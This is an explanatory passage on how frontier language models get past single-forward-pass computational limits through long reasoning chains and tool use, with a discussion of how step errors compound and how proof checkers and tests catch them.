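Current frontier models can exceed the limits of a single forward pass because they write long chains of reasoning and run other programs. A model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100,000 compares about 10,000 times as many pairs of tokens as it would in one pass over the input. It also performs 100,000 passes in sequence, and each can use what the earlier ones produced. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks only when it could reason first.

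Tools extend what a model can do even further. A model that cannot find the parity of a long string in one pass can write a one-line program that does, and an ordinary computer will run it correctly at any practical length. The model then has to find a suitable procedure but not carry it out. The limits on a single pass, such as TC0 or T² operations, have not prevented frontier models from proving hard theorems by combining long reasoning with tools.

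Kraus and colleagues' limit concerns guaranteed success at every length with a fixed set of tokens, so it doesn't apply to these systems either. A real model works within a finite context window and can use numbers or variable names as markers. If the model runs a program, the program's memory stores the current values.

Small errors matter more as reasoning gets longer. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it would do so about 90% of the time. Proof checkers and software tests let a model catch many of its mistakes and try again, so it can complete long computations even when individual steps are unreliable.
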